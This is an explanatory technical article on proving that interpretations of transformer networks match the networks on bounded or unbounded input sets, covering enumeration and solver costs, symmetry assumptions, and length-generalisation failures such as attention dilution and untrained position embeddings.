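# Bounded and unbounded equivalence guarantees for interpretations of neural networks

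## What it means for an interpretation to match a network

An interpretation of a neural network is a program or rule claimed to compute the same function as the network or some part of it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, derive interpretations by inspecting weights and internal activations, and they mostly support them with examples. A proof gives stronger support by establishing that the network and the interpretation agree on every input in some set, and its strength depends heavily on that set. A bounded guarantee covers a finite set, usually all inputs up to a stated length. An unbounded guarantee covers inputs of every length, so it needs an argument that extends to lengths nobody has checked.

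### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Context Window*, a newsletter introduction, puts the average English token at about three-quarters of a word. The vocabulary Σ is the finite set of tokens that the model uses. An input is a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of length $n$, and the context window is the largest $n$ that the model accepts.

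Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the results through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, give the standard definition. At the current position the head computes a score $s_j$ for each position j, by multiplying a vector from the current position with a vector from position j and scaling the result. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

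$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The head's output is a weighted sum of vectors computed from all the positions. After the last layer, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary and predicts the token with the highest logit.

The running example is a single attention head with the interpretation "it copies the largest number in the input". Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one head, on this task. Each input is four integers from a vocabulary of 0 to 63, and the right answer is the largest. The researchers inspected the weights and found a two-part mechanism. First, the attention score rises with the size of the number, by about 1.24 per step on average, so a number gets roughly 3.4 times the attention weight of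 the number just below it. Second, the head copies, giving a large logit to any number with a large attention weight. The interpretation is the program $P(x) = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$.

### Four choices behind the word "equivalent"

The claim "The head copies the largest number" is too vague to prove. A provable version has to specify the object being interpreted, the output being compared, the inputs covered and the error allowed.

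An interpretation can be compared with the whole model, a single component, or a circuit, which is a subset of components thought to be responsible for a behaviour while the rest stay fixed or switched off. It can also be compared with a surrogate, a simpler model checked in place of one that is too hard to encode. Even in the toy model, the head and the whole model differ slightly, because a direct path runs from the final token to the logits and bypasses the head. The path's contribution is small, but a theorem about the head alone leaves it out. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate whole small transformers into programs in a language whose operations mirror attention, then compare program and model. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) compare a circuit with the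 full network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compare one component of a language model with a more readable network trained to imitate it, and point out that many published interpretations describe the imitation rather than the component itself.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, keeps these objects apart by giving each link its own formula. Write M for the model, C for the circuit, S for the surrogate, P for the program, D for the set of inputs and d for the decision that each network makes:

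$$\forall x \in D:\quad d(C,x) = d(M,x), \qquad d(S,x) = d(C,x), \qquad P(x) = d(S,x)$$

P describes the model's decisions on D when all three links hold on D. Proving only the last link establishes something only about the surrogate. Somani also warns that, without the first link, a circuit optimised to agree with P may not be the model's own mechanism.

As for the output, the strictest choice is to compare every logit. A weaker one is the projected decision, the network's choice among a few candidate tokens T:

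$$d_T(M,x) = \arg\max_{t \in T} M_t(x)$$

Here $M_t(x)$ is the logit of token t. Somani uses this projection for quotation marks, where the task is only to choose between a single and a double closing quote. The projection can hide wrong predictions because it ignores every token outside T. Suppose the head's input contains 62 and 63, and the model gives 63 a logit of 5, 62 a logit of 4, and the irrelevant number 7 a logit of 9. With T = {62, 63}, the projected decision is 63, which is correct, although the model actually predicts 7.

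The declared domain is the finite set of inputs for which someone claims the proof holds. Somani's largest result covers only 1,280 fixed prompts. Hadad and colleagues, who work with image models, instead use continuous regions around known inputs, because a circuit that agrees with its network at a list of points can disagree after a very small change to one of them. Ladner and Althoff similarly use a region for text that encloses the vectors of a sentence's synonyms. Such a region contains infinitely many points, but the result is still bounded in input length because every point in the region represents an input of the same length.

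Definitions of a match also differ in how much disagreement they tolerate. Exact agreement allows none. Hadad and colleagues, like Ladner and Althoff, allow the two outputs to differ by at most a number δ. A value of δ is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. For a replacement network at layer 1 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Ladner and Althoff certify a δ below 1, and they note that rewording the input shifts the model's own activations by about as much. Even a small δ on the logits does not guarantee the same prediction, because two logits less than 2δ apart can swap order. Huang and colleagues instead accept a program as faithful when its predictions match the model's on at least 90% of inputs, which limits how often the program can differ from the model, but not by how much.

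### The two claims as formulas

Now fix the whole model as the object, the projected decision as the output and exact agreement as the tolerance. Let $\Sigma^{\le N}$ be the set of all sequences over the vocabulary with length between 1 and N, and $\Sigma^*$ the set of all finite sequences, however long. The bounded claim is

$$\forall x \in \Sigma^{\le N}:\quad d_T(M,x) = P(x)$$

and the unbounded claim is

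$$\forall x \in \Sigma^{*}:\quad d_T(M,x) = P(x)$$

The bounded and unbounded claims differ only in the set of inputs they cover. A counterexample to either is an x in that set with $d_T(M,x) \neq P(x)$. For the bounded claim, a computer can in principle try every x, or pass the search to an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. The unbounded claim can't be checked by trying every x, because $\Sigma^*$ has infinitely many members, though each is finite. The unbounded claim implies the bounded one for each N. To prove the unbounded claim from bounded ones, the bounded claim must hold for every N, since a proof for N = 4 doesn't cover inputs of length 5.

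An unbounded claim requires the network to have a defined output at every length, which is easy to overlook. The models of Gross and colleagues learned one position vector for each of four positions. Because there is no fifth vector, an unbounded claim about such a model has no content, rather than being false, until someone decides what that vector should be. Other transformers compute position vectors with formulas that extend to any length, such as the sines and cosines in the original design.

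The program "take the maximum" is defined for four numbers or four million. Huang and colleagues contrast programs, which apply uniformly across input lengths, with circuits, which are usually tied to particular lengths and templates. So anyone who offers a program as an interpretation also makes a claim, perhaps unintentionally, about what the network does at lengths where nobody has examined it.

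### Matching the network, solving the task, passing a test

People often confuse three claims: that the interpretation matches the network, that the network solves its task, and that the network scored perfectly on a sample. An example small enough to check by hand shows how they differ. The inputs are the nine ordered pairs of numbers from {1, 2, 3}, the task is to output the larger number, and a tester tries only (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3).

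| What the network outputs | Proposed interpretation | Interpretation matches network on all nine | Network solves task on all nine | Network perfect on sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second number | "second number" | yes | no | yes |
| larger number | "second number" | no | yes | yes |
| first number | "first number" | yes | no | no |
| second number | "larger number" | no | no | yes |

The last row is the most worrying. The interpretation is the task rule, the network's score is perfect, and the interpretation agrees with the network on every pair the tester tried, yet the pair (3,1) refutes both general claims. The only implication among the three claims is that a network that solves the task on the whole domain also scores perfectly on any sample from that domain. When the interpretation is the task rule, as with "largest number", saying that it matches the network is the same as saying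 that the network solves the task, which probably explains some of the confusion.

Gross and colleagues report that the real models have an average accuracy of 0.9992 over all inputs. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, inputs of length four, so an average model gets around 13,000 of them wrong. A tester who drew 1,000 inputs at random would find no errors in such a model about 45% of the time. The copying half of the mechanism is also approximate, because the head does not reliably boost the copied number the most when that number is below about seven. "Copies the largest number" is thus an excellent summary of these models, but it is false as an exact claim about every input.

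Longer inputs can make the problem worse. The blog post *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* considers the same kind of model on a long run of 62s followed by a single 63. Each 62 gets less attention weight than the 63, but together they can outweigh it, and the model then outputs 62. In this effect, called attention dilution, the weight on a relevant token falls as competing tokens accumulate. Such sequences are so rare among random inputs that ordinary testing would almost never include one.

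### Same function, different interpretation

An equivalence theorem about inputs and outputs, bounded or unbounded, cannot show which algorithm a network uses when two algorithms always give the same output. For example, "sort the numbers and take the last" and "weight the largest most heavily and copy it" give the same output on every input of every length.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define equivalence between interpretations by comparing the models that implement them. They treat a language model as a function on $\Sigma^*$ and a task as a subset S of it. An interpretation must reproduce a circuit's causal structure at a coarser level, with an output error of at most η across S. Because one circuit can have several such interpretations and one interpretation can fit many circuits, they compare sets of implementations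 rather than single pairs. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements either one also implements the other. They are ε-approximately equivalent if the largest distance from any member of either set of implementations to the other set is below ε.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, then check whether a model's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score is near 1 if the model's own variant is closer about half the time, and 0 if it is always closer. They tested this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six interpretations by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and used 100 transformers for each. The sorting interpretations scored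 0.43 with one another on average, and 0.01 against the counting ones. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so it would have been hard to distinguish them by their answers alone.

The score is statistical evidence from sampled variants and falls well short of a proof. The definition also leaves sequence length open, because S may be a finite set of short sequences or an infinite set with no maximum length. Equivalence proofs generally aim to show a simpler but still demanding property, that the interpretation and the network give the same output on the same input.

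### The objection that inputs are never unbounded

Every deployed model has a maximum context length of $T$ tokens and never processes a longer input. Why, then, would anyone need a theorem that covers every string in $\Sigma^*$?

This is correct for a particular deployed model. A proof over $\Sigma^{\le T}$ would cover every sequence the model can receive, and the unbounded theorem would add only cases that never occur. A model with learned position vectors isn't defined on those longer sequences.

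Strobl and colleagues answer the objection on behalf of formal language theory, which treats a "language" as a set of sequences and asks which languages a transformer can recognise. A fixed maximum length makes every language finite, so many classes of language that theorists want to distinguish become the same. A finite language also needs no algorithm, since a large enough lookup table will recognise it. They add that the maximum keeps growing, and cite the 128,000 tokens of GPT-4 Turbo. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reported a window of a million tokens, and according to *The million token models*, a newsletter piece, Meta claims ten million for Llama 4 Scout. Strobl and colleagues also observe that the limits predicted by theory appear at quite modest lengths. There are theoretical reasons to think that transformers cannot recognise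 PARITY, the task of telling whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, and in experiments transformers failed to learn it on sequences of 2 to 50 symbols.

The collapse is a strong argument about classes of languages, but it is weaker when applied to a single interpretation. It is still a substantive question whether this network computes the maximum on all inputs up to length T, and the answer could be no. Growing context windows don't settle much either, because a developer who extends a window usually retrains the model, and a proof about the old weights would no longer apply anyway.

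The objection's main weakness is that its bound is too large to check directly. Gross and colleagues chose length four because it was the longest at which they could feasibly run their model on every input. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of one million, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ sequences of full length, a number with 301,030 digits. A proof that covers only lengths up to a feasible N leaves almost all of $\Sigma^{\le T}$ unexamined, and an argument that covers all lengths together can be the easier way to reach T.

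## Why vocabulary size and sequence length set the cost

At each position in a sequence there are V possible tokens, where V is the size of the vocabulary, and the choice at one position places no limit on the others. There are therefore $V^n$ sequences of length n. Summing over the lengths up to N gives the number of inputs that a bounded claim covers:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} V^n = V + V^2 + \dots + V^N = \frac{V(V^N - 1)}{V - 1}$$

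Most of these inputs have the full length N. Their share is about (V − 1)/V, or 83% for a vocabulary of six tokens and 98% for one of 64, so the shorter inputs add little computation.

Making the sequences one token longer multiplies the number of full-length inputs by V. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by $2^n$, because each of the n positions then has twice as many options. Which change adds more inputs depends on the starting point. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens and sequences of length four, an extra position multiplies the count by 64, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 16. The two factors are equal at length six, and at length ten doubling the vocabulary multiplies the count by 1,024.

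Gross and colleagues' estimates of the computation needed for their largest-number models follow this pattern. With 64 tokens, running a model on every input takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations at length four, $2^{54}$ at length five, $2^{86}$ at length ten and $2^{148}$ at length 20. The last figure is about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Doubling the vocabulary at length ten raises the estimate from $2^{86}$ to $2^{96}$. The number of operations grows in proportion to $V^{n+1}nd$, where $d$ is the width of the model's vectors. The factor $V^n$ counts the inputs, and the remaining $Vnd$ reflects the operations in a single run, which also increase with the vocabulary because the model stores a vector for every token.

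### Three vocabularies and their running times

The table assumes a computer that checks a million inputs a second.

| Vocabulary | Lengths covered | Inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 symbols | 1 to 7 | 335,922 | 0.3 seconds |
| 64 numbers | 4 | 16,777,216 | 17 seconds |
| 50,257 tokens (GPT-2) | 2 | about 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 50,257 tokens (GPT-2) | 3 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
| 50,257 tokens (GPT-2) | 4 | about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 years |

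The six-symbol domain comes from *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026), which ran small trained networks on every input in it. The domain has 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 + 7,776 + 46,656 + 279,936 = 335,922 inputs. The networks are Transformer Programs, a restricted kind of transformer that a researcher can convert into readable Python code after training.

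A million checks a second is a reasonable rate for the 64-number model. The estimate of $2^{47}$ operations for $2^{24}$ inputs is about 8 million operations per input, so this rate requires about 8 trillion operations a second, which a single modern graphics card can perform. GPT-2 is thousands of times larger, so its checks would take longer than the table shows.

Four tokens make about three English words. Ten thousand such computers would cut the 200,000 years to 20, but a fifth token would raise the time on those same computers to about a million years, because each extra token multiplies the time by 50,257.

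### Why a solver does not escape the growth

An SMT solver treats the tokens as unknowns, so it can rule out millions of inputs with one deduction instead of trying them one at a time. In the largest-number model, for example, a proof that the head copies correctly whenever the largest number has more than 95% of the attention would settle all such inputs at once.

The search always ends in principle. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that, for every class of transformer encoder that a computer can run, an algorithm can decide whether an encoder accepts at least one input up to a stated length. The difficulty is the amount of computation required, which comes largely from case splits and products of unknowns.

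Case splits arise wherever a network behaves differently on either side of a threshold. LeakyReLU, an activation function used between the linear steps of a network, returns x when x is at least zero and αx when x is negative, for a constant α. If the constraints don't determine the sign of x, the solver has to consider both cases, and k such activations allow up to $2^k$ combinations. Somani encodes a circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, and a single prompt produces 9,216 LeakyReLU constraints. Every sign follows by arithmetic when the prompt is fixed, but if the tokens were unknown, that many activations would in principle allow up to $2^{9{,}216}$ sign patterns. Each input produces only one pattern, so at most $V^n$ of them can occur, but the solver has to find which ones.

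The final prediction adds more comparisons, because the solver must compare a token's logit with that of every other candidate to prove that it is the highest. This takes one comparison when the choice is between two quotation marks and 50,256 when it covers GPT-2's whole vocabulary. Needing fewer comparisons is a practical reason to prove claims about projected decisions, despite what they leave out.

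Attention is harder still. When the tokens are unknown, so are the two vectors behind each attention score, the query q and the key $k_j$, and the score becomes a sum of products of unknowns:

$$s_j = q_1 k_{j,1} + q_2 k_{j,2} + \dots + q_d k_{j,d}$$

The head's weighted sum has the same problem because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown vectors. Solvers have efficient methods for linear constraints, where each unknown is multiplied only by a constant, but those methods don't handle products of unknowns. Longer sequences need more of these products, because a head that compares every position with every other has $n^2$ scores. Somani reports that naive encodings of neural circuits remain intractable at GPT-2's width of 768.

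Some of the solver's work depends on the architecture. Somani replaces softmax, which contains exponentials, with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, and removes layer normalisation, which needs square roots and division. In a model with about 8,000 parameters and 32 tokens, a solver-friendly form of normalisation produced about 113,000 logical assertions per connection in the circuit. Removing normalisation reduced this to 66,000. Replacing the learned attention scores with a symbolic rule reduced it to 31,000, though this figure is for a newly extracted circuit. These reductions are large, but they require changing the network, so they don't help to prove a theorem about an existing model.

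### When running every input is faster

Lee and colleagues tried both methods on the same task, double histogram, in which the network must state, at each position, how many distinct symbols occur as often as the symbol there. For the input 1, 5, 1, 2 the answer is 1, 2, 1, 2, because only the 1 occurs twice, while the 5 and the 2 each occur once. The learned program has four layers and 96 learned components. They translated it into constraints for Z3, a widely used SMT solver, and used the solver to search for a counterexample at each length.

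The total length includes the start token, so a total length of seven leaves six free symbols, or 46,656 inputs. The solver took 5,923 seconds, about 100 minutes, to rule out a counterexample. At total length eight, with seven free symbols and 279,936 inputs, it had not finished after eight hours. The researchers then ran the Python program on all of these inputs and found no errors.

They don't report how long the direct run took. At total length seven, the solver spent about an eighth of a second per input, so running every input would have been faster if each run took less than that. At total length eight, the unfinished search had already taken a tenth of a second per input.

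The number of inputs increased sixfold, and the solver's time increased by a factor of at least 4.9. The exact factor is unknown, so the timings don't show that the solver's time grows faster than the number of inputs. Lee and colleagues also caution that one program and one encoding don't establish a general law. The result is still good evidence that enumeration can beat a solver on a small discrete domain, even for a network designed to be easy to translate into logic.

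Another advantage of enumeration is that it runs the program itself. A solver checks a translation of it, and a mistake in the translation can produce false counterexamples or hide real ones. Lee and colleagues therefore accepted a counterexample only after the Python program gave a wrong answer on it.

Somani's largest check also works one prompt at a time. Once a prompt is fixed, the symbolic attention rule selects known positions, every activation has a known sign, and the circuit reduces to exact fractions that a computer can compare. Building the older, all-in-one encoding took about 494 seconds for a single input. The prompt-by-prompt method took 66.61 seconds for the entire declared domain, with no measurable time spent on solver search. Somani says enumeration is enough for comparing decisions on a list of prompts. Symbolic methods are needed for claims that cover infinitely many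 cases, such as "no change of up to 0.01 in each component of this internal vector alters the decision".

### The same strain in ordinary software

Checking ordinary programs leads to similar growth. Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation*, study a tool that compares a program with its compiler-optimised version. The tool replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body (the bound) and passes the result to an SMT solver. They write that even bounds below five can make the formulas too large to solve. The copies multiply when loops are nested. For a test function with three nested loops, a bound of 10 makes 1,000 copies of the innermost body, and a bound of 15 makes 3,375. The tool verified this function at 10 and timed out at every higher bound, with a limit of ten seconds per solver query.

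Jelvani and colleagues got further by giving each loop its own bound. The tool could verify the same function with bounds of 15, 15 and 6, which make 1,350 copies, or with bounds of 15, 2 and 15, which make 450. A similar trade-off should work for a language model. A declared domain could contain every pair of GPT-2 tokens and all sequences of up to seven tokens drawn from a chosen set of six. Checking those sequences would add almost no computation.

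*Neural Model Checking*, by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, reports that fully verifying even a small circuit module can take days or never finish, so hardware engineers often settle for a bounded check. Software and hardware engineers have a stronger reason than interpretability researchers to tolerate slow solvers, because even a function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, too many to run. A toy transformer with six symbols is unusual in having few enough inputs to run them all.

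### A table with the vocabulary in the exponent

In the formula $V^n$, the length is the exponent, but some ways of representing a task make the vocabulary size the exponent instead. Lee and colleagues wrote a program by hand for frequency ranking, where the output lists each distinct symbol once, from most to least common, and breaks ties by first appearance. The matching rule in a Transformer Program can test equality but can't directly test whether one position comes before another. Their program therefore counts each symbol, finds where it first occurs, and looks up the answer in a table.

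Each of the V symbols can occur up to N times, so the table grows roughly as $N^V$. Doubling the length multiplies the size by $2^V$, and adding one symbol multiplies it by N. For six symbols and length 100, $N^V$ is $10^{12}$, while the number of sequences is about $6.5 \times 10^{77}$. For 64 symbols and length four, $N^V$ is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, but there are fewer than 17 million sequences, so storing the answer to every input would take far less space. Counts are a compact summary when sequences are long and the vocabulary is small, but language models have very large vocabularies. Lee and colleagues don't claim that their construction is the most efficient possible.

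### Shrinking the set, and what each method assumes

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of inputs, so the obvious way to reduce it is to check fewer inputs and argue that the network must behave the same way on the rest. This can save an enormous amount of computation, but the argument always relies on an assumption about the network that is often false.

The largest saving comes from treating tokens as interchangeable. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) separates interchangeable tokens, such as the variables in a formula, from tokens with fixed meanings, such as "and" and "or". If every token is interchangeable, only the pattern of repetition matters. A sequence of four tokens has 15 possible patterns, from all the same to all different, whether the vocabulary has 64 tokens or 50,257. The 335,922 inputs in the six-symbol domain fall into 1,154 patterns.

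For a renaming f, the required premise is

$$\forall x \in D:\quad d(M, f(x)) = f(d(M,x))$$

so renaming the input must rename the network's answer in the same way, or leave it unchanged if the answer is a count. It is easy to see that "count the symbols" has this property. The network may not, because a standard transformer learns a separate embedding, the vector that represents a token, for each member of the vocabulary. Unless the embeddings behave alike in every later calculation, a result for one token says nothing certain about another. The histogram code that Lee and colleagues extracted has a branch for the case where the current symbol is 4, and a correct branch for 4 doesn't guarantee a correct branch for 5. The largest-number head copies 40 reliably but not 3. Somani found a larger contrast between closing quotation marks and closing brackets, although both tasks consist of finding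 the opening mark and copying its type. A quotation circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, while the bracket circuit that got all 512 right had 340 connections and used all 144 attention heads.

Testing the premise on every input takes at least as much computation as the original check, so the premise helps only when the architecture guarantees it. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (2024) aims for such a guarantee with embeddings designed to make renaming harmless. This approach is useful for new models trained on logic or code but helps little with existing language models.

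Researchers can also ignore token order. In the length-four model, keeping the final token separate and ignoring the order of the other three reduces 16,777,216 inputs to 2,928,640. This is valid only if the order of those three tokens doesn't affect the network's output, which is only nearly true of the trained models. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993. An exact proof must account for even a change this small.

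A prompt template avoids these assumptions by narrowing the claim. Suppose a ten-token sentence has two blanks and each blank accepts 100 names. There are 10,000 ways to fill it in, compared with about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten GPT-2 tokens. A proof covering all 10,000 is sound without further assumptions, but applying the result to other sentences requires assuming that the fixed words make no difference. Somani's experiments give good reason to doubt this. One bracket circuit was exact on the 256 prompts used to select it and wrong on nine of 256 new ones. Another, selected on 512 prompts, was still wrong on one of 256. Repetition can also make a template set look larger than it is. Somani's pilot data had 128 rows, which were 16 different prompts repeated eight times each.

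The safest method is to bound a whole group of inputs at once. Gross and colleagues use it to shorten their proofs about average accuracy. They group inputs that share the same largest number and final number, and whose other numbers are all smaller than the largest by at least a chosen gap. They then suppose that copying any of these smaller numbers does as much damage as copying the worst one. If the largest number still scores highest, the model is right on every input in the group, and nobody has to run them separately. This worst-case bound is an inequality that the researchers can prove from the weights, without assuming a symmetry. But it is imprecise. If the largest number doesn't score highest under the worst-case assumptions, the proof has to count the whole group as unproved, even when the model gets every input in it right.

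## How an interpretation true of short inputs fails on long ones

A network can agree with its interpretation on every input up to length N but disagree on an input one token longer. Sometimes the reason is trivial, such as when the network has no output label for the longer input's answer. The harder cases come from arithmetic that changes as inputs grow.

On long inputs, the network can stop solving its task while the interpretation still describes what it does, or the interpretation can stop describing the network. One failure can occur without the other only when the interpretation differs from the task rule.

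### Attention dilution

Consider an idealised largest-number head that copies cleanly, so that each number's logit is the total attention weight on its copies. The input contains the largest number once and a smaller rival m times, with attention scores $s^*$ and $s$. Before softmax scales the weights to sum to 1, the largest number has $r = e^{s^*-s}$ times the weight of one rival. Its share of the attention is

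$$\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + m\,e^{s}} = \frac{r}{r+m}$$

and the rivals together get m/(r + m). The head is right as long as m is smaller than r. Suppose r is 20 and the input is the run of 62s followed by a single 63.

| Input | Length | Share of the 63 | Head outputs | "Largest number" | "Largest total weight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nineteen 62s, one 63 | 20 | 51.3% | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| twenty 62s, one 63 | 21 | 50% | tie | 63 | tie |
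| twenty-one 62s, one 63 | 22 | 48.8% | 62 | 63 | 62 |

The last column is a second interpretation, which adds up the weights on each number's copies and outputs the number with the largest total:

$$P_w(x) = \arg\max_v\; c_v(x)\,w_v$$

Here $c_v(x)$ is the number of times v occurs in the input and $w_v$ is the weight of one copy. This program matches the idealised head at every length, including the lengths where the head gets the task wrong. But it is much less readable than "copies the largest number", because it needs 64 weights.

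Failures are rare at first. Of the 4,194,304 sequences of length 22 containing only 62s and 63s, the head fails on the 22 with exactly one 63.

The attention heads that Gross and colleagues trained have a much smaller margin, because their scores rise by only about 1.24 each time the number increases by one. Against three 62s, a 63 gets 53% of the attention, and against four it would get only 46%. With clean copying and these average scores, the models would always output the largest number only up to length four, the length at which the researchers checked them. It would take 12 copies of 61 or 42 copies of 60 to outweigh a 63.

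The head is right on every input up to length N only if r exceeds N − 1. For a window of a million tokens, that means a score gap of at least 13.8, compared with 3.0 when r is 20. Another remedy is to multiply all scores by the logarithm of the input length n. The ratio then becomes $n^{g}$, where g is the original score gap, and stays above n − 1 at every length if g is at least 1. The standard softmax does not include this scaling, but *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds it into its theoretical model.

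Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, measured dilution in trained heads. Their task is to copy the token a fixed number of places, K, before the last one, with a vocabulary of 20 tokens. They trained on lengths 8 to 16 and tested up to 48. If $\bar r$ is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target, the target's share at length n is

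$$a(n) = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}$$

which is the earlier formula with $\bar r = 1/r$ and m = n − 1. A fitted curve of nearly this form accounted for 91% to 94% of the variation in their measurements. With K = 1, it puts the target's share at about 54% at length 48. Accuracy fell from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48, yet in every run and at every length the head's attention, averaged over inputs, peaked on the correct position. "Attends most to the previous token" was thus still a good description of the head when "outputs the previous token" was wrong on 17% of inputs.

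Deeper networks dilute individual tokens too. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that changing one token, other than the last, moves a transformer's final output by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{\ell-1}}{n}$$

where ℓ is the number of layers and C is a constant for that transformer. In a long run of 62s, changing one of them to 63 changes the correct answer, but this bound shrinks towards zero. It follows that no fixed transformer of this kind can name the largest number at every length with a constant margin between the top two logits, even if it computes with unlimited precision. The theorem has little force at practical lengths, however. With 12 layers, the fraction multiplying C does not drop below 1 until n reaches about 5 × 10¹⁷ tokens.

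### Positions that short inputs never reach

Dilution comes from weights that short inputs do exercise. Learned absolute position embeddings create a more basic problem, because the vector for position N + 1 takes no part in any computation on an input of length N or less. Let M and M′ be two networks that differ only in their vectors for positions after N. Then

$$\forall x \in \Sigma^{\le N}:\quad d(M,x) = d(M',x)$$

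so any check up to length N must give the same verdict on both, however differently they behave afterwards.

Suppose the idealised head adds a learned number to the score at each position. In both M and M′ that number is 0 at positions 1 to 4, so the two networks agree on every input of up to four tokens. At position 5 it is 0 in M and −10 in M′. On the input 62, 62, 62, 62, 63, the final 63 has weight 20 in M, against a total of 4 for the 62s, so M outputs 63. In M′ the 63 has weight $20e^{-10}$, or about 0.0009, so M′ outputs 62.

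Even if all the position vectors in a deployed model with a 1,024-token window are well trained rather than random, checking an interpretation on inputs of up to four tokens tests only four of them.

If training never used the later positions, there is little reason to expect the right behaviour there. Singh and colleagues show that training leaves the vectors for unused positions at their random starting values or, with weight decay (a penalty that shrinks parameters), pulls them towards zero. Heads with learned absolute positions had an accuracy of 1.00 within the training lengths and about 0.07 beyond them, where guessing gives 0.05. Stretching the table of position vectors, reusing the last trained vector and rescaling the position numbers all left accuracy at chance. On long inputs the heads attended to a fixed position inside the training range, so the interpretation "copies the token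 K places back" no longer described them.

The same thing happened in a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer, which had to shift a whole sequence by three places. With learned positions, its accuracy at length 48 was 0.37, close to the fraction of positions covered in training, one third.

One remedy, used by Huang, Yang and colleagues, is to start each training example at a random position, so that short examples also train the later position vectors. A bounded proof then has to cover every possible starting position too. With 150 position vectors, an input of length 50 can start at any of 101 positions.

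Rotary encoding has no table of position vectors to leave untrained. It splits the query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query is at position n, the key is at position t and $R_n$ and $R_t$ are their rotations, then

$$(R_n q)^\top (R_t k) = q^\top R_{t-n}\,k$$

The score depends on the distance t − n and not on either position separately, so a preference for the previous token carries over to longer inputs. In the two-layer network, rotary encoding kept accuracy at 1.00 up to length 48.

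A longer input still introduces distances that no shorter one contains. For example, a head with a single rotating pair that completes a turn every 50 positions would give the token 51 places back the same score as the token one place back. Up to length 51 the head attends most to the previous token, but at length 52 it splits its attention equally between those two tokens. Real heads combine many speeds of rotation, which makes an exact repeat unlikely, and Singh and colleagues found none in the range they tested. But a check up to N doesn't rule out a repeat at greater distances.

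Other relative schemes fail in different ways. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance at a fixed rate, which let the head find the previous token but not the token two positions back. A scheme modelled on Google's T5 language model learns a separate score adjustment for each short distance and a single adjustment for all long ones. Past a certain length, longer inputs use only adjustments that have already been tested, but the far tokens still take attention away from the target, and accuracy fell as low as 0.44.

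A transformer with no position encoding has no position parameters, but it can still represent some information about order because no token attends to later ones. A check on short inputs can exercise every weight in such a network, but not every combination of values that the weights will produce on long inputs.

Knowing the position scheme isn't enough to predict whether a head will work on longer inputs. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proposes a score for whether a head will keep working at length L, calculated from positions alone. Induction heads, which look for an earlier copy of the current token and copy what came after it, can extend to longer inputs with a score of zero because they find their target by content. A low score also doesn't show that no weights can do the task. For one task with sine and cosine positions,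 the score was 0.45 and fitting the head to short inputs did not select weights that work at length 60, although such weights exist. A high score without success on longer inputs occurs in only one of the five kinds of failure that the paper lists.

### Rounding

The formulas so far treat weights as exact numbers, but a computer stores them with limited precision. Strobl and colleagues credit Merrill and Sabharwal with the argument that, with a constant number of bits, a head can't attend equally to every token of a long enough input, because all the weights round to zero.

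Suppose an attention head decides whether an input contains more a's than b's. It gives each of the n tokens a weight of 1/n, counts an a as +1 and a b as −1, and adds up the weighted values. Suppose also that it rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 1/256. Up to length 511, all the weights in an input round to the same positive number, so the total has the correct sign and the interpretation "more a's than b's" is exact. From length 513, 1/n is closer to zero than to 1/256, so every weight rounds to zero and the head outputs zero whether or not the input contains more a's than b's.

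With common number formats, this point occurs at much longer inputs. The smallest positive number in 16-bit floating point is $2^{-24}$, so equal weights round to zero only beyond about 33.5 million tokens. Adding the weights can fail at much shorter lengths. If the input is slightly longer than 4,096 tokens, a running total in the same format stops growing at one half, because each new weight is too small to change it. Software usually keeps such totals in 32 bits, which avoids the problem at that length.

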